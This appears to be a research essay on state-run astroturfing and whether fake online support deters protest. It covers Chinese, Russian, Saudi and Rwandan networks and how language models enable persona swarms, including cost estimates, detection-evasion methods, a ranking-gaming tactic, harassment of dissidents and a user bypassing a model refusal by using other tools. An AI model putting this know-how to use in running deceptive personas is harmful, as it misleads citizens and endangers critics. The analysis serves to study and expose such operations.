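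Bier's pool would be roughly 30 to 60 times as big as the largest Chinese state network that Twitter disclosed under its previous owners. That network, disclosed in 2020, had 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 that amplified them. The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* notes that X published no data, did not explain the figure and named none of the accounts. X may well have evidence that outsiders lack, such as login records, but a later accusation from the company gives some reason for caution. X blamed Chinese bots for stirring up opposition to American data centres, and when Linvill searched for an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots, he found 90 posts, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

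### Bots and trolls in Russia

*Why Botter* (Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues, 2022) examined about 32 million tweets on Russian politics from 2015 to 2018 and identified 1,516 pro-government accounts that were almost certainly automated. It compared what these bots did on days when at least 1,000 people protested in the streets, days when 15 leading opposition and independent accounts tweeted at least five times as much as usual, and ten randomly chosen days. Only two of the 24 days of heavy opposition and independent tweeting coincided with street protests.

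The bots reacted to both street protests and opposition tweets, but more strongly to the tweets. Each posted about one extra tweet when the opposition was busy online and about a quarter of a tweet extra during protests. They also retweeted a wider range of accounts, which is consistent with flooding, and this increase was about twice as large when the opposition was busy online as during protests. They tweeted more about Vladimir Putin when the opposition was active online, but less than usual during protests. Only their mentions of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny increased more during protests, and that effect was tiny.

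Stukal and colleagues conclude that these bots served mainly to control online discussion, and less to keep people off the streets. The increase in bot activity around street protests was about the same when the analysis included the three days beforehand, so the bots may have been active while people were still deciding whether to go. But all 1,516 bots together added only about 1,500 tweets on a busy day online. The method was also designed to favour crude bots that human coders can recognise, so it would have missed a convincing persona.

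It is also unclear who ran them. Stukal and colleagues suggest that politicians and businesspeople may pay for bots to show their loyalty to the Kremlin, and that regional officials use them to inflate their own popularity figures. For most regional governors, bots made up between 13 and 63 percent of their Instagram followers. As in Zhanggong, some of the fake support may have been meant for people higher up to see.

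Russia also employed people to post online. *Dictators in the Spotlight* (Sobolev, 2019) used a list of several hundred paid "trolls" that journalists had published, along with almost half a million of their posts on the blogging site LiveJournal from 2014 and 2015. Most of the posts had nothing to do with politics. The trolls wrote heavily about Ukraine and the economy at first, but within about six months their mix of subjects looked much like everyone else's, so a reader would have struggled to spot them. A statistical model did much better, and 96 percent of the accounts it labelled as trolls were on the list. Word choice and timing helped the model identify them, since ordinary users rarely posted between 2 am and noon.

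Sobolev then looked at about 80,000 discussions that the trolls had joined. He compared what people were talking about shortly before and after a troll's comment, assuming the conversation would otherwise have continued much as it was. The trolls moved discussions away from politically charged subjects but did not get people talking along pro-government lines. They had no apparent effect when the subject was unemployment, prices or slow growth, perhaps because people are harder to distract from problems they experience in daily life.

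This matches the Chinese evidence surprisingly well, given that the trolls Sobolev studied took part in arguments and Zhanggong's civil servants avoided them. In both countries, the achievable aim seems to have been changing the subject. None of these studies tested whether this changes what readers believe about each other.

### A Saudi network for hire

Contractors have also done this work outside China. In December 2019 Twitter removed 5,929 accounts that it traced to Smaat, a Saudi marketing company that also managed accounts for government departments. Twitter described them as the core of a network of more than 88,000 accounts. The accounts liked, retweeted and replied to messages that favoured the Saudi authorities, and also tweeted about many unrelated subjects, which made the political activity harder to notice. The aim seems to have been to make official messages look popular. That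 is closer to synthetic consensus than anything in the Zhanggong emails, although likes and retweets are a crude form of it.

### No count of protests prevented

The Chinese emails are good evidence of what officials intended, and the Russian data show when the bots became active. King and colleagues say that they could not measure how distracting the posts were. Stukal and colleagues measured what bots posted but did not know who read it. Sobolev came closest to measuring an effect, but only on the next few comments in a discussion. His dissertation links a pro-government rally in Moscow to fewer protests elsewhere, but we can infer little about blog comments from a street rally.

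Zhanggong's 1,100 posts about the China Dream and the local economy may have made no difference, because few people in Jiangxi were likely to riot over events in Xinjiang. The protests of November 2022 faded, but by then local governments had relaxed the Covid rules and the police were tracking down people who had taken part.

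## Whether fake or organised support changes beliefs and turnout

We can't tell from the leaked emails and the bot data whether organised commentary kept anyone at home, but researchers have tested most of the steps by which it could. Opponents must be hiding their views. Fake posts must then change what Marta thinks other people want, and that must change either her own opinion of the government or her decision to go to the square. Different teams have studied these steps in different countries, so the results don't always fit together.

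### How many people hide their opposition

People who hide their views from neighbours may hide them from pollsters too, so researchers use list experiments. They show a random half of respondents a list of three politicians, and the other half the same list plus the ruler. Each person says only how many of the politicians they support. If the first group averages 1.1 and the second 1.9, the difference of 0.8 means that about 80 percent support the ruler, although no respondent has had to say whether they do.

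*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used experiments to estimate Putin's true support in Russia in early 2015, when his approval ratings were above 80 percent. The estimate was about 80 percent, within ten points of what people said when asked directly. According to Columbia's school of international affairs (SIPA), 6 to 7 percent of people hid their views in the first experiment and 8 to 9 percent in the second.

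Even this small gap may not be real. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, the same researchers describe a check using Fidel Castro, a former Cuban leader Russians had no obvious reason to lie about. When asked directly, 60 percent backed him, but the list estimate was nine points lower. Lists therefore seem to understate support even for people who aren't controversial, perhaps because respondents count less carefully when a list is longer. A bias of that size would explain the whole gap for Putin.

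The team repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022, and Putin then seemed 10 to 20 points less popular than the polls suggested. But the placebo lists again pointed to a downward bias, and Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) warn in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* against taking the gap at face value. On balance, they think he was about as popular as the polls indicated.

There is stronger evidence of hidden opposition in China. Researchers surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and about 2,000 in November, balancing the sample against the census by age, gender, income and province. They asked about the government directly and then through lists of statements.

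| Statement | Agreed when asked directly (June) | Agreed according to the lists |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |
| I would not protest, because I fear the consequences | About 5% | Nearly 40% |

We calculated the 5 percent in the last row from the 64 percent who said they would not protest and the 8 percent of them who gave fear as the reason.

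A bias as large as the one for Castro would explain only about a third of the average gap in support. Careless answers are another possible cause. If people pick numbers at random, from 0 to 3 for the short list and 0 to 4 for the long one, the average answers differ by half a point, which pulls every estimate towards 50 percent. That would make Xi look less popular and fear look more common, as in the table. But at least 60 percent of respondents would have to answer at random to produce gaps this large, and the results hardly changed when the researchers excluded people who seemed inattentive. The researchers suspect that the lists still miss some opposition, because people who think the government monitors the internet may not trust a list either.

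Other Chinese list experiments found less overstatement. One put it at 5 to 14 points for trust in central and local government, and a face-to-face survey found almost none. Interviewers have reported that people sometimes count the items on their fingers, which makes their answers less private. *In Search of Self-Censorship* describes the evidence for preference falsification under authoritarian rule as limited. One study it cites found that people's answers to sensitive and harmless questions about the regime diverged after a local political purge in China, as Kuran would expect if the purge made honesty riskier.

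The Chinese survey also shows that publicly stated preferences can mislead officials about which groups are loyal. Members of the Han majority were less likely than ethnic minorities to say they supported Xi when asked directly, but about 20 percentage points more likely to support him in the list experiment. The most likely explanation is that minorities face more repression and so hide their views more.

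### What a few fake comments do to perceived opinion

Astroturfing is fake grassroots support. The University of Passau's *New article published* summarises an experiment by Thomas Zerback and Florian Töpfl, who found that even a few astroturfing comments could shift readers' perceptions of public opinion towards the view the comments favoured. So the bus driver and the student could affect Marta's estimate even if she didn't read thousands of posts.

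The study also tested three kinds of "inoculation", warnings meant to protect readers before they see the fake comments. Only the "refutational-same" version worked, and its effect soon wore off. It rebuts the same arguments that the fake comments go on to make. To use it against a government's personas, someone would have to know in advance what they were going to write and keep repeating the rebuttal.

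Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (*The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, 2020) showed fake pro-Russian comments to 2,353 people and measured their opinions and how certain they were of those opinions. If fake comments change both a reader's own views and her sense of what others think, it is hard to tell which of the two later affects her behaviour.

These results seem to conflict with the research that Cabrera and colleagues cite, which found that what people see online only slightly affects their estimates of public opinion. The setting may explain the difference. Participants in an experiment read the comments because the researcher puts them on the screen, and they answer questions soon afterwards. Marta sees the same comments among everything else in her feed, then spends the day talking to customers. The experiments are good evidence that fake comments can change perceived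 opinion, but much weaker evidence about how long the change lasts. They also asked participants what other people think, not how many would risk arrest, and Marta might believe that most of the city agrees with her but still expect almost nobody to protest.

### When people learn that a ruler is losing support

If Marta comes to think the government is popular, she may keep quiet, as Kuran's model predicts, or she may start to like it more. In surveys from the 2000s, between 12 and 17 percent of Putin's supporters said one reason they supported him was that people around them respected him. But these answers can't show that his popularity won them over, because people who like a politician also tend to assume that others do.

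In *Endogenous Popularity* (2023), Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues tested this with four surveys in Russia. Putin's approval was then a little over 60 percent, a clear majority but well below the 80 percent or more he had after the annexation of Crimea. The researchers could therefore truthfully describe the same figure in two ways. They told some respondents that it represented a strong and stable majority, and others that only that share of Russians supported him and that his rating was lower than in recent years. The remaining respondents heard neither description.

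| Survey | Respondents | Support with no message | Change after "strong majority" | Change after "lower than before" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, November 2020 | 1,554 | 63% | −2 points | −8 points |
| National, June 2021 | 1,503 | 52% | +1 | −6 |
| Regional, August 2021 | 16,329 | 56% | 0 | −11 |
| National, September 2021 | 1,277 | 67% | −2 | −7 |

News of falling support lowered support in every survey, although the June result was only borderline statistically significant. News of a strong majority had no measurable effect overall, though it raised support somewhat among older people.

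In the regional survey, Buckley and colleagues also used a list experiment to see whether people had changed their minds or only what they were willing to say. The bad news cut support by 12 points in the list experiment, about as much as in the direct answers, so the change seems to have been sincere. This comparison is more reliable than the earlier ones because any bias in the list method should be the same whichever message people heard.

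In Kuran's model, a person's private preference is separate from her estimate of what others think. The Russian result suggests that the estimate can change the preference. Marta might turn against the government because she learns that her neighbours have. A cascade would then create new opponents as it grew, as well as exposing hidden ones.

For an incumbent, the difference between the two messages matters more than the average effect. Personas that praise a government already known to be popular may achieve nothing, but personas that stop people noticing that a government is losing popularity could protect perhaps 6 to 11 points of its support. This agrees with the earlier argument that fake praise can help a government, even if nobody believes it, by making criticism uninformative.

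It isn't clear why the good news had no effect. Buckley and colleagues suggest that most people already knew Putin was popular, citing a survey in which about 42 percent of Russians believed that a majority backed him. But more than half didn't believe this, so the message should have been news to them. They also suggest that people pay more attention to bad news, which seems at least as likely. People may also discount good news about a ruler who controls television, though the surveys did not test this.

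### When people learn how many others will march

*Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) comes closest of these studies to Marta's decision. It concerns the march that Hong Kong's democracy movement held every 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China. On 24 June 2016 the researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and what share of the other students surveyed planned to. Students earned a bonus for guessing within two percentage points of the true figure, which was 17 percent. The average guess was close, but individual guesses varied widely.

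On 30 June, the day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure. They then asked everyone again how many of the others would actually turn out. Two weeks later they asked who had gone. Of the 1,234 students who finished all three parts, 873 had guessed too low and 361 too high, so the true figure raised some students' expectations and lowered others'.

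Students who had guessed too low raised their estimate of turnout by about 4.5 points after hearing the information, compared with similar students who did not hear it, and those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5. In a threshold model, the first group should have become more likely to march and the second less likely, but the opposite happened. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Cantoni and colleagues report.

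| What the student had guessed | Marched, if not told the true figure | Marched, if told |
|---|---|---|
| Too few others would go | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Too many others would go | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Across the whole sample, the information moved expectations by about six points and turnout by 2.7 points in the opposite direction. The change in turnout is large given that only 3 percent of the students marched, but it rests on the choices of 37 people. To check whether chance could explain the results, the researchers used a computer to randomly reassign students to the two groups 10,000 times, and the results held up. The evidence is stronger for students who guessed too high than for those who guessed too low.

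Turnout was self-reported, so fear could have distorted it. Cantoni and colleagues used list experiments to check whether the students hid their political views. The students answered honestly about disliking the Communist Party and supporting independence. They hid only their support for using violence, which was 17 percentage points higher in the list experiment than when they were asked directly, so those who had joined a peaceful march two weeks earlier probably felt safe saying so.

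Cantoni and colleagues offer three reasons why a student might stay away from a bigger march. The first is free riding, because once enough people come to show that the movement is alive, one more adds little. Consistent with this, more altruistic students were more likely to march. The second is the risk of a crackdown, which students thought was more likely at a large march than at a small one, although they also thought a large march was more likely to succeed. The third is that going to a small march is a stronger sign of commitment. Students who went after learning that fewer others would come had more strongly anti-government friends than the other marchers.

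These reasons depend on local conditions. In 2016, Hong Kong tolerated marches, the movement had lasted for years, and nobody expected a single march to bring down the government. Cantoni and colleagues expect the opposite effect in a single uprising that either topples a dictator or ends in defeat. Where any protest is illegal, a crackdown is nearly certain whatever the size of the crowd, so a larger crowd only lowers the risk to each person. Shadmehr's distinction between modest movements and those that aim to topple a regime supports the same conclusion.

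An incumbent that made a routine march look small could increase attendance. The estimates imply that each percentage point reduction in expected turnout made a student about half a percentage point more likely to go. Cantoni and colleagues caution against reading that number too literally, because the students may also have revised their estimate of turnout in the whole city. The researchers also gave students a true figure from a trusted source. Many strangers predicting low turnout would be a less reliable source and might have less effect in either direction.

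### Why social media still raises turnout

Two large studies found that social networks increase protest. Since these networks make crowds easier to foresee, this suggests that people don't always stay at home when they expect a crowd.

Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, studied the Russian protests of December 2011, which followed fraud in a parliamentary election. Of the 625 cities in their sample, 133 had a demonstration on the first weekend. Cities where many people used VK, Russia's largest social network, may have differed in other ways that made protest more likely, so the study relied on an accident in the network's history. Its founder, Pavel Durov, launched VK in 2006 by inviting students at his university in St Petersburg, and their friends and relatives at home joined early. Cities that sent more students there while Durov was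 a student therefore had more VK users in 2011. Sending more students a few years earlier or later made no difference to VK use.

Cities with 10 percent more VK users had 19 percent more protesters. The chance of any protest was 4.6 percentage points higher according to the article's introduction, but 4.6 percent higher, or only about one point, according to its abstract. The number of VK users in 2011 did not predict protests in the same cities before VK existed, which makes it more likely that VK caused the difference.

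Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK increased protest turnout mainly by making it easier to coordinate, since people could see when and where to go and which of their friends were going. The increase did not come from turning people against the government. Cities with more users gave pro-government parties and candidates more votes, and a few weeks before the election, people there were less likely to say they were ready to protest. Public posts on the network were, on average, not hostile to the regime. The effect on protest was stronger in larger cities and appeared only once the share of users passed a critical level.

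Synthetic consensus may not protect an incumbent, because an angry minority can use a platform to find each other even when it is full of loyal posts and its users sincerely like the government more on average. But larger cities had fewer protests when their users were split between VK and Facebook, even with the same total number of users. Personas might therefore reduce protest by making people distrust open platforms enough to move into small private groups, without changing anyone's estimate of the opposition's size.

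The Russian and Hong Kong results can both be right. Students in Hong Kong already knew the date of the march and probably knew whether their close friends were going, so the researchers could only change their estimate of how many strangers would attend. VK provided all three kinds of information at once. Cantoni and colleagues make the same point about earlier research on social networks, which cannot separate the effect of learning a protest's time and place from the effect of learning how many people will come.

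China is a harder test because the censors delete calls to protest. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) combined 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 with records of protests and strikes from 2006 to 2017, mostly gathered from Radio Free Asia. They used how often users in one city reposted messages from another on unrelated subjects to measure how closely the two cities were connected. They then tested whether, after Weibo arrived, protests spread between connected cities more than those cities' history would predict.

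Because of Weibo, a protest in one city raised the chance of protests in other cities within two days by 34 percent of its average level, and the figure for strikes was 21 percent. Protests also spread between causes, for instance from corruption to pollution. Just before Weibo began, the largest wave of protests in any week reached cities with about 4 percent of China's population. Qin and colleagues estimate that by 2013 the largest wave would have reached 6 percent without Weibo and almost 15 percent with it.

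Posts that helped people organise were scarce, as the censors intended. The roughly four million posts about protests and strikes mostly explained their causes, and many of the most widely shared expressed anger at the government and sympathy for the protesters. Such a post gives no date or meeting place, but people in other cities can learn from it that somebody has dared to protest, and perhaps that the authorities allowed it. Qin and colleagues can't tell whether readers responded to that information or to the anger.

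Their results cover a period when China's commentators were already at work, so any distraction they created did not stop protests from spreading. It may have slowed them, but nobody knows how far the protests would have spread without it. Slow responses may have been part of the problem. About 28 percent of reposts came within an hour of the original message, and 75 percent within a day. After the Shanshan riots, Zhanggong's commentators took up to two and a half hours to write hundreds of posts.

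Most of these protests were about unpaid wages, corrupt officials or other local grievances, and the government often tolerates protests of this kind. These cases show that news of one protest encourages others under heavy censorship, but they do not show that the same would happen with a movement against the Communist Party itself.

### Russia's fake Americans in 2016

The best-known study of the effects of a state's fake accounts is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds. They found no evidence of a meaningful relationship between seeing posts from Russia's fake accounts and changes in people's policy views, polarisation or votes.

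Most users had little to respond to. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The fake posts made up less than 3 percent of that total, whereas in the dilution model personas had to make up about 37 percent of visible voices. The typical user saw none. Strong Republicans, most of whom were going to vote for Russia's preferred candidate anyway, saw roughly nine times as many as Democrats or independents did.

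The survey also provides very little evidence about the effect of heavy exposure, because the 1 percent of respondents who received most of the Russian posts were only about 15 people. The result is best read as showing that light exposure had little effect.

A government addressing its own citizens would have several advantages over the Russian operation. It can order platforms to promote its accounts and remove its critics' posts, so its share of what people see could be far higher. It can also run accounts for years, in the local language, that discuss local issues such as the hospital. By election day, 75 to 80 percent of Americans' exposure to the Russian posts came through reposts by ordinary accounts they had chosen to follow, and a state with millions of members in its youth league can supply many such accounts itself. But citizens of an authoritarian state may be quicker to suspect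 praise of the government than Americans were to suspect political posts from strangers.

The more important difference is in what people were deciding. Voting is secret, so a Democrat in Ohio could vote as she liked whatever she thought her neighbours believed, but Marta's safety depends on how many others come to the protest. Personas would have to work by changing beliefs about other people's willingness to protest, and Eady and colleagues measured neither those beliefs nor protest itself. Their null result is good reason to doubt that a small number of fake accounts can change what people want, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a large number could change what people expect others to do.

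### Which steps hold up

The evidence is strongest for hidden opposition in China, where public and private answers differ by more than known flaws in the method can easily explain. Russians may have had very little opposition to hide, at least in 2015, and a government with that much sincere support has less need of fake citizens. There is also credible evidence that fake comments change what people think others believe, but only over short periods and among people who were made to read them. Buckley and colleagues' result on falling popularity is unlikely to be a fluke because it appeared in four separate surveys, but it concerns support for a leader, not willingness to protest.

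The last step, from expected turnout to actual turnout, is the weakest. The Hong Kong experiment is the most direct test, and its result is unfavourable to the incumbent. It is reasonable to expect people to behave differently in an uprising against a dictatorship, and this fits both the theory and much of the history of 1989, but Cantoni and colleagues did not test it. An experiment there would endanger the participants, and the researchers would need to know who had marched.

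None of these studies followed people from seeing fake posts, to forming beliefs about others, to protesting or staying home. Huang's experiment with crude propaganda came close, but the propaganda openly came from the state and nobody observed whether the participants protested. Huang and Cruz studied the right mechanism, people's beliefs about others, but an AI persona has to produce those beliefs while posing as a citizen. The studies also didn't test whether it can do so well enough to keep someone like Marta at home when the regime's survival is at stake.

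## What language models add, and how governments have used them

To keep Marta at home, a persona has to pass for one of her neighbours and appear in her feed before the platform removes it. Language models have made it much easier to pass for a neighbour, but they help less with getting into her feed. Many of the operations that companies and researchers have exposed since 2024 reached hardly anyone.

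### What a swarm could do that older networks could not

Each of the five features by which Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm removes a limit on older operations.

| Feature of a swarm | What older operations did | What Marta might see |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | Accounts with thin profiles repeated a message | The bus driver asks in June about something she wrote in March |
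| A shared goal in varied words | Many accounts posted the same text | The bus driver, the mother and the student never sound alike |
| Adjustment to responses in real time | Staff planned posts and revised them by hand | She ignores talk of foreign money, so the student mentions arrests |
| Little human oversight | Staff wrote or scheduled the posts | Someone answers her at three in the morning |
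| Presence on several platforms | Staff managed each platform separately | The student also turns up in her neighbourhood group |

Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of AI agents to map who is connected to whom, test many versions of a message and keep the ones that work. They also think the agents could operate at the edges of social networks, where mobilisation often begins. Much of this is a forecast.

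Targeting selected people could take less effort than diluting a whole city's feeds. In the earlier example with thresholds averaging 25 percent and a standard deviation of 15 points, about 5 percent of the city protests without waiting for anyone. The next 4 percent, about 20,000 people, join once they do. If personas talked all 20,000 out of going, the protest would stall at 5 percent. A swarm of personas could hold 20,000 separate conversations in three days, but a local propaganda office could not.

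But the personas would have to talk almost all of the 20,000 out of going. If they succeeded with 90 percent, the protest would still grow past half the city, in 13 steps instead of six. The government would also have to know who the 20,000 were, and thresholds are hard to measure before people act.

### Whether people can tell, and whether it matters

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, had people hold two five-minute text chats at once, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used internet slang, participants picked it 73 percent of the time, far more often than they picked the real person. Without those instructions, they picked it 36 percent of the time. Models have improved much since then, so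 people would probably be no better at telling them from humans now.

Those participants knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to identify it. Marta isn't looking for machines when she reads about the clinic, so a persona can fool her more easily. But it has to keep fooling her for much longer than five minutes. Some of her customers may drive buses, and one of them could mention that nobody at the depot has heard of this man. A persona that claims to be local is easier to check than one that claims to live far away, but it has to claim to be local if it is going to tell her what people in her own city will do.

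Models can also change people's minds. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory work in which models shifted deep-seated beliefs. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain (*Science*, December 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a model changed political opinions more than reading a message did. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, although more of those claims were then wrong. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. This is a reason to doubt that a swarm would gain much from fitting its messages to each reader, one of the advantages Schroeder and colleagues expect it to have.

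The experiments measured what people thought about political issues. Marta already dislikes the government, so a persona that wants to keep her at home has to change what she expects other people to do on Saturday. A long argument full of facts is not much use for that. The student can tell her that he isn't going and that none of his friends are, but whether she believes him depends on who she thinks he is. Passing for human is therefore probably more useful than arguing with facts, but the studies of human-likeness did not test whether it changes how many people anyone expects to turn out.

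### What 448 million comments would cost

King and colleagues' estimate for China in 2013, 448 million posts, gives an idea of how much writing a large government might want. Companies charge for language models by the token, a fragment of a word. Suppose each comment takes 500 tokens of instructions and context and 50 tokens of output. The whole year's posts then take

448 million × 550 ≈ 246 billion tokens

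At $1 per million tokens, which is more than several companies charged for their small models in 2025, that costs about $246,000. If the context grows to 5,000 tokens so that each persona can draw on its past conversations, the cost rises to about $2.3 million. With a larger model at ten times the price, it would be about $23 million.

People would take much longer than a language model to write 448 million comments. At one comment every two minutes, the work would take about 15 million hours, or a year for some 7,500 full-time staff. At the rumoured rate of half a yuan per post, the comments would have cost 224 million yuan, about $36 million at the 2013 exchange rate. The lowest AI cost estimate is less than a hundredth of that.

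The labor that language models save may not matter much to China, which has more than 20 million volunteers. They could write all 448 million comments if each wrote about 22 a year. Smaller governments without a mass youth league stand to gain more, because software can do work they could never have found enough people to do. China also gains abroad because, as Ohlberg points out, it has few commentators who write well in foreign languages.

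A government can run a model itself instead of buying access from a company that might refuse or report it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* cites experiments in which small, openly available models on ordinary computers reduced the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voices of invented people. It adds that nobody has tested these models in a real coordinated campaign.

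### Accounts, reach and detection

If each persona posts ten comments a day, posting 448 million comments a year takes about 123,000 accounts. Many platforms require a phone number to open an account, and sellers offer numbers that will receive a single verification code. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks the prices of these numbers. The average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. Verifying 123,000 accounts once would therefore cost about $32,000 at the American price and about $600,000 at the Japanese one.

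How long the accounts survive matters more than the price of opening them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese operation in which, by the operators' own count, platforms removed almost 200 accounts within a few days. If an account lasts a week instead of a year, the government needs 52 times as many. Verification alone would then cost about $1.7 million at the American price and $31 million at the Japanese one, far more than the cheapest text would cost.

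Operators can make accounts last longer by imitating how people use them. Ohlberg reports that GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company, gave up posting in bulk because Western platforms kept detecting it. Each of its personas now posts from one device, with a stable internet address and within a fixed time zone. This makes coordination harder to see but the operation more expensive to expand. If 123,000 personas each needed a $50 phone, the total would be about $6 million, some 25 times the cost of the cheapest text.

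A persona that stays online still needs readers. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts from a Russian content operation drew tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch drew almost none. It concluded that the popularity of the posting accounts probably mattered more than the use of AI. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives figures for several networks Meta removed from Facebook and Instagram, all of which used some AI-made material.

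| Network | Accounts and pages removed | Followers | Spent on ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, aimed at France and Africa | 38 | About 190,000 | $21,400 |
| Israeli influence-for-hire network, aimed at eight countries | 1,263 | About 280,000 | $100 |
| Iranian network, aimed at the United States | 35 | About 79,400 | None reported |
| Russian fake think tank, aimed mainly at France | 24 | About 400 | $6,400 |

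The fake think tank had the most elaborate personas. Its analysts and journalists had AI-generated faces, and the same faces talked to the camera in AI-generated videos. Its operators also planted research papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic sites. They gained about 400 followers, at $16 each. The network run from France and Spain paid about 11 cents per follower. It built an audience with patriotic adverts that avoided politics, then put political posts into the same people's feeds. Any of these networks may have fake followers, so the figures are only a rough guide.

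The Israeli network used AI to reach more people as well as to write. In a method its operators called "Mother-Child", clusters of automated accounts wrote comments tailored to each post on the network's main pages, so that the platform's ranking would show those pages to more people. Personas that nobody reads could still be useful in this way, by making one account look popular instead of each trying to become popular.

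Meta says that it still finds such networks through their behaviour, their technical traces and the links between accounts, which AI doesn't easily hide. That is good evidence about the networks it caught, but it doesn't show how many it missed. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to learn to imitate the patterns of real grassroots movements. They note that platforms have a weak incentive to look, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue.

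Most of these obstacles are smaller for a government on a platform it controls. It can tell phone companies to supply the numbers, tell the platform to leave the accounts alone, and have the ranking changed so that Marta sees the accounts' posts. But where citizens talk on X, Facebook or Telegram, their own government faces much the same obstacles as a foreign one. GoLaxy's documents call Western platforms "uncontrolled overseas environments".

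### Rwanda before the 2024 election

The best-documented network to promote a sitting government with AI-written posts supported Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. In *Old Despots, New Tricks*, Wack, Linvill and Warren (2024) identified at least 464 accounts on X that had posted more than 650,000 messages since January 2024. At the end of May, a group of news organisations published "Rwanda Classified", a series that examined the suspicious death of John Williams Ntwali, a journalist who had criticised the government. Morgan Wack wrote in allAfrica (2024) that the accounts flooded discussion of the series with praise for the government and with unrelated material, including posts about sports clubs. Some attacked the reporters. Several accounts later promoted Kagame's campaign for the July election.

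The total comes to about 1,400 messages per account, or roughly eight a day, which people could have written. The model helped by varying the wording. Researchers had caught most earlier networks because many accounts posted identical text, but this one used ChatGPT to write posts that were similar but not identical. However, the operators carelessly left their instructions to the model in some posts.

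OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) describes accounts that the company then banned. Its investigators noticed that thousands of short messages about the benefits of the ruling party begin to resemble each other, because there are only so many synonyms and sentence structures to use. None of the posts they found had more than single-digit likes, replies or shares. But the campaign's hashtags were at times among the ten most popular on X in Rwanda, although other accounts were using them too. People who follow none of the fake accounts can see a hashtag on that list, where they see a number but no argument. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) describes pro-government accounts that also appeared to boost hashtags during the protests there.

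Rwandans may not have been the main audience. According to Africa Confidential, just over half of the messages supported Rwanda's position on the war in eastern Congo, and OpenAI found that most of the comments were in English. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* reports that only about 36 percent of people in Africa were online in 2025. The people online included the journalists, officials and diaspora commentators who shape national debate. Observers who use social media to judge public opinion could mistake fake agreement there for the view of the country.

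Wack expected the posts to serve as evidence that Kagame was popular and the election legitimate. Kagame had won more than 98 percent of the vote in 2017, and the authorities had kept opposition candidates out of the race. The network is therefore a clear example of flooding and an attempt at synthetic consensus, but there was no sign of a protest for it to prevent. It seems to have outlasted the election, since Forbidden Stories' *The Kagame regime has maintained its disinformation habit* found one of its accounts attacking South Africa's president with images from Grok, the AI system built into X.

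It is also uncertain who ran the network. OpenAI traced the accounts it banned to individuals in Rwanda but did not say they worked for the state.

### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI learned about a much larger Chinese effort because somebody connected to law enforcement used ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". One report claimed that 300 operators in the writer's province were running influence operations, and others referred to similar teams elsewhere. Teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run. The police used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and produce posts.

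The same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. The model refused, but the campaign went ahead anyway, and the user later asked ChatGPT to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. A refusal by one company's model therefore did little to stop the operation, and OpenAI would not have known about it if the user had written the reports without help.

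The campaign had almost no audience. OpenAI found videos with no more than four views and posts with no replies. In one report on its wider work, the unit said it had posted more than 50,000 times on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of the posts, under 0.3 percent, had attracted more than 300 shares or comments.

Harassment may have worked better. The user described more than 100 tactics, many of them aimed at individual critics. Operators spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. They claimed to have posted abuse at another critic, Hui Bo, until he replied in anger, reported his replies to X by the thousand, and opened dozens of accounts that copied his name and picture. OpenAI could not confirm the reports to X, but found that X had restricted his account and that searching for his name brought up the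 copies. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely.

Officials have reason to exaggerate in status reports, and Hui's account was still active at the end of November 2025. But the claims fit the earlier calculation, in which fear did more than dilution to stop a protest. A few hundred operators can't make up a third of the voices on X, but they can harass the few dozen people whom others would follow.

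These operations also took place inside China. The user referred to millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones, but OpenAI could not see how many people read them or what they thought. The reports stressed combining online work with police work. In one case, police arrested and questioned a young woman they suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. In another, officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. If Marta's doubts about Saturday came partly from a stranger's post and partly from a police visit to her neighbour, it would be hard to say which had kept her at home.

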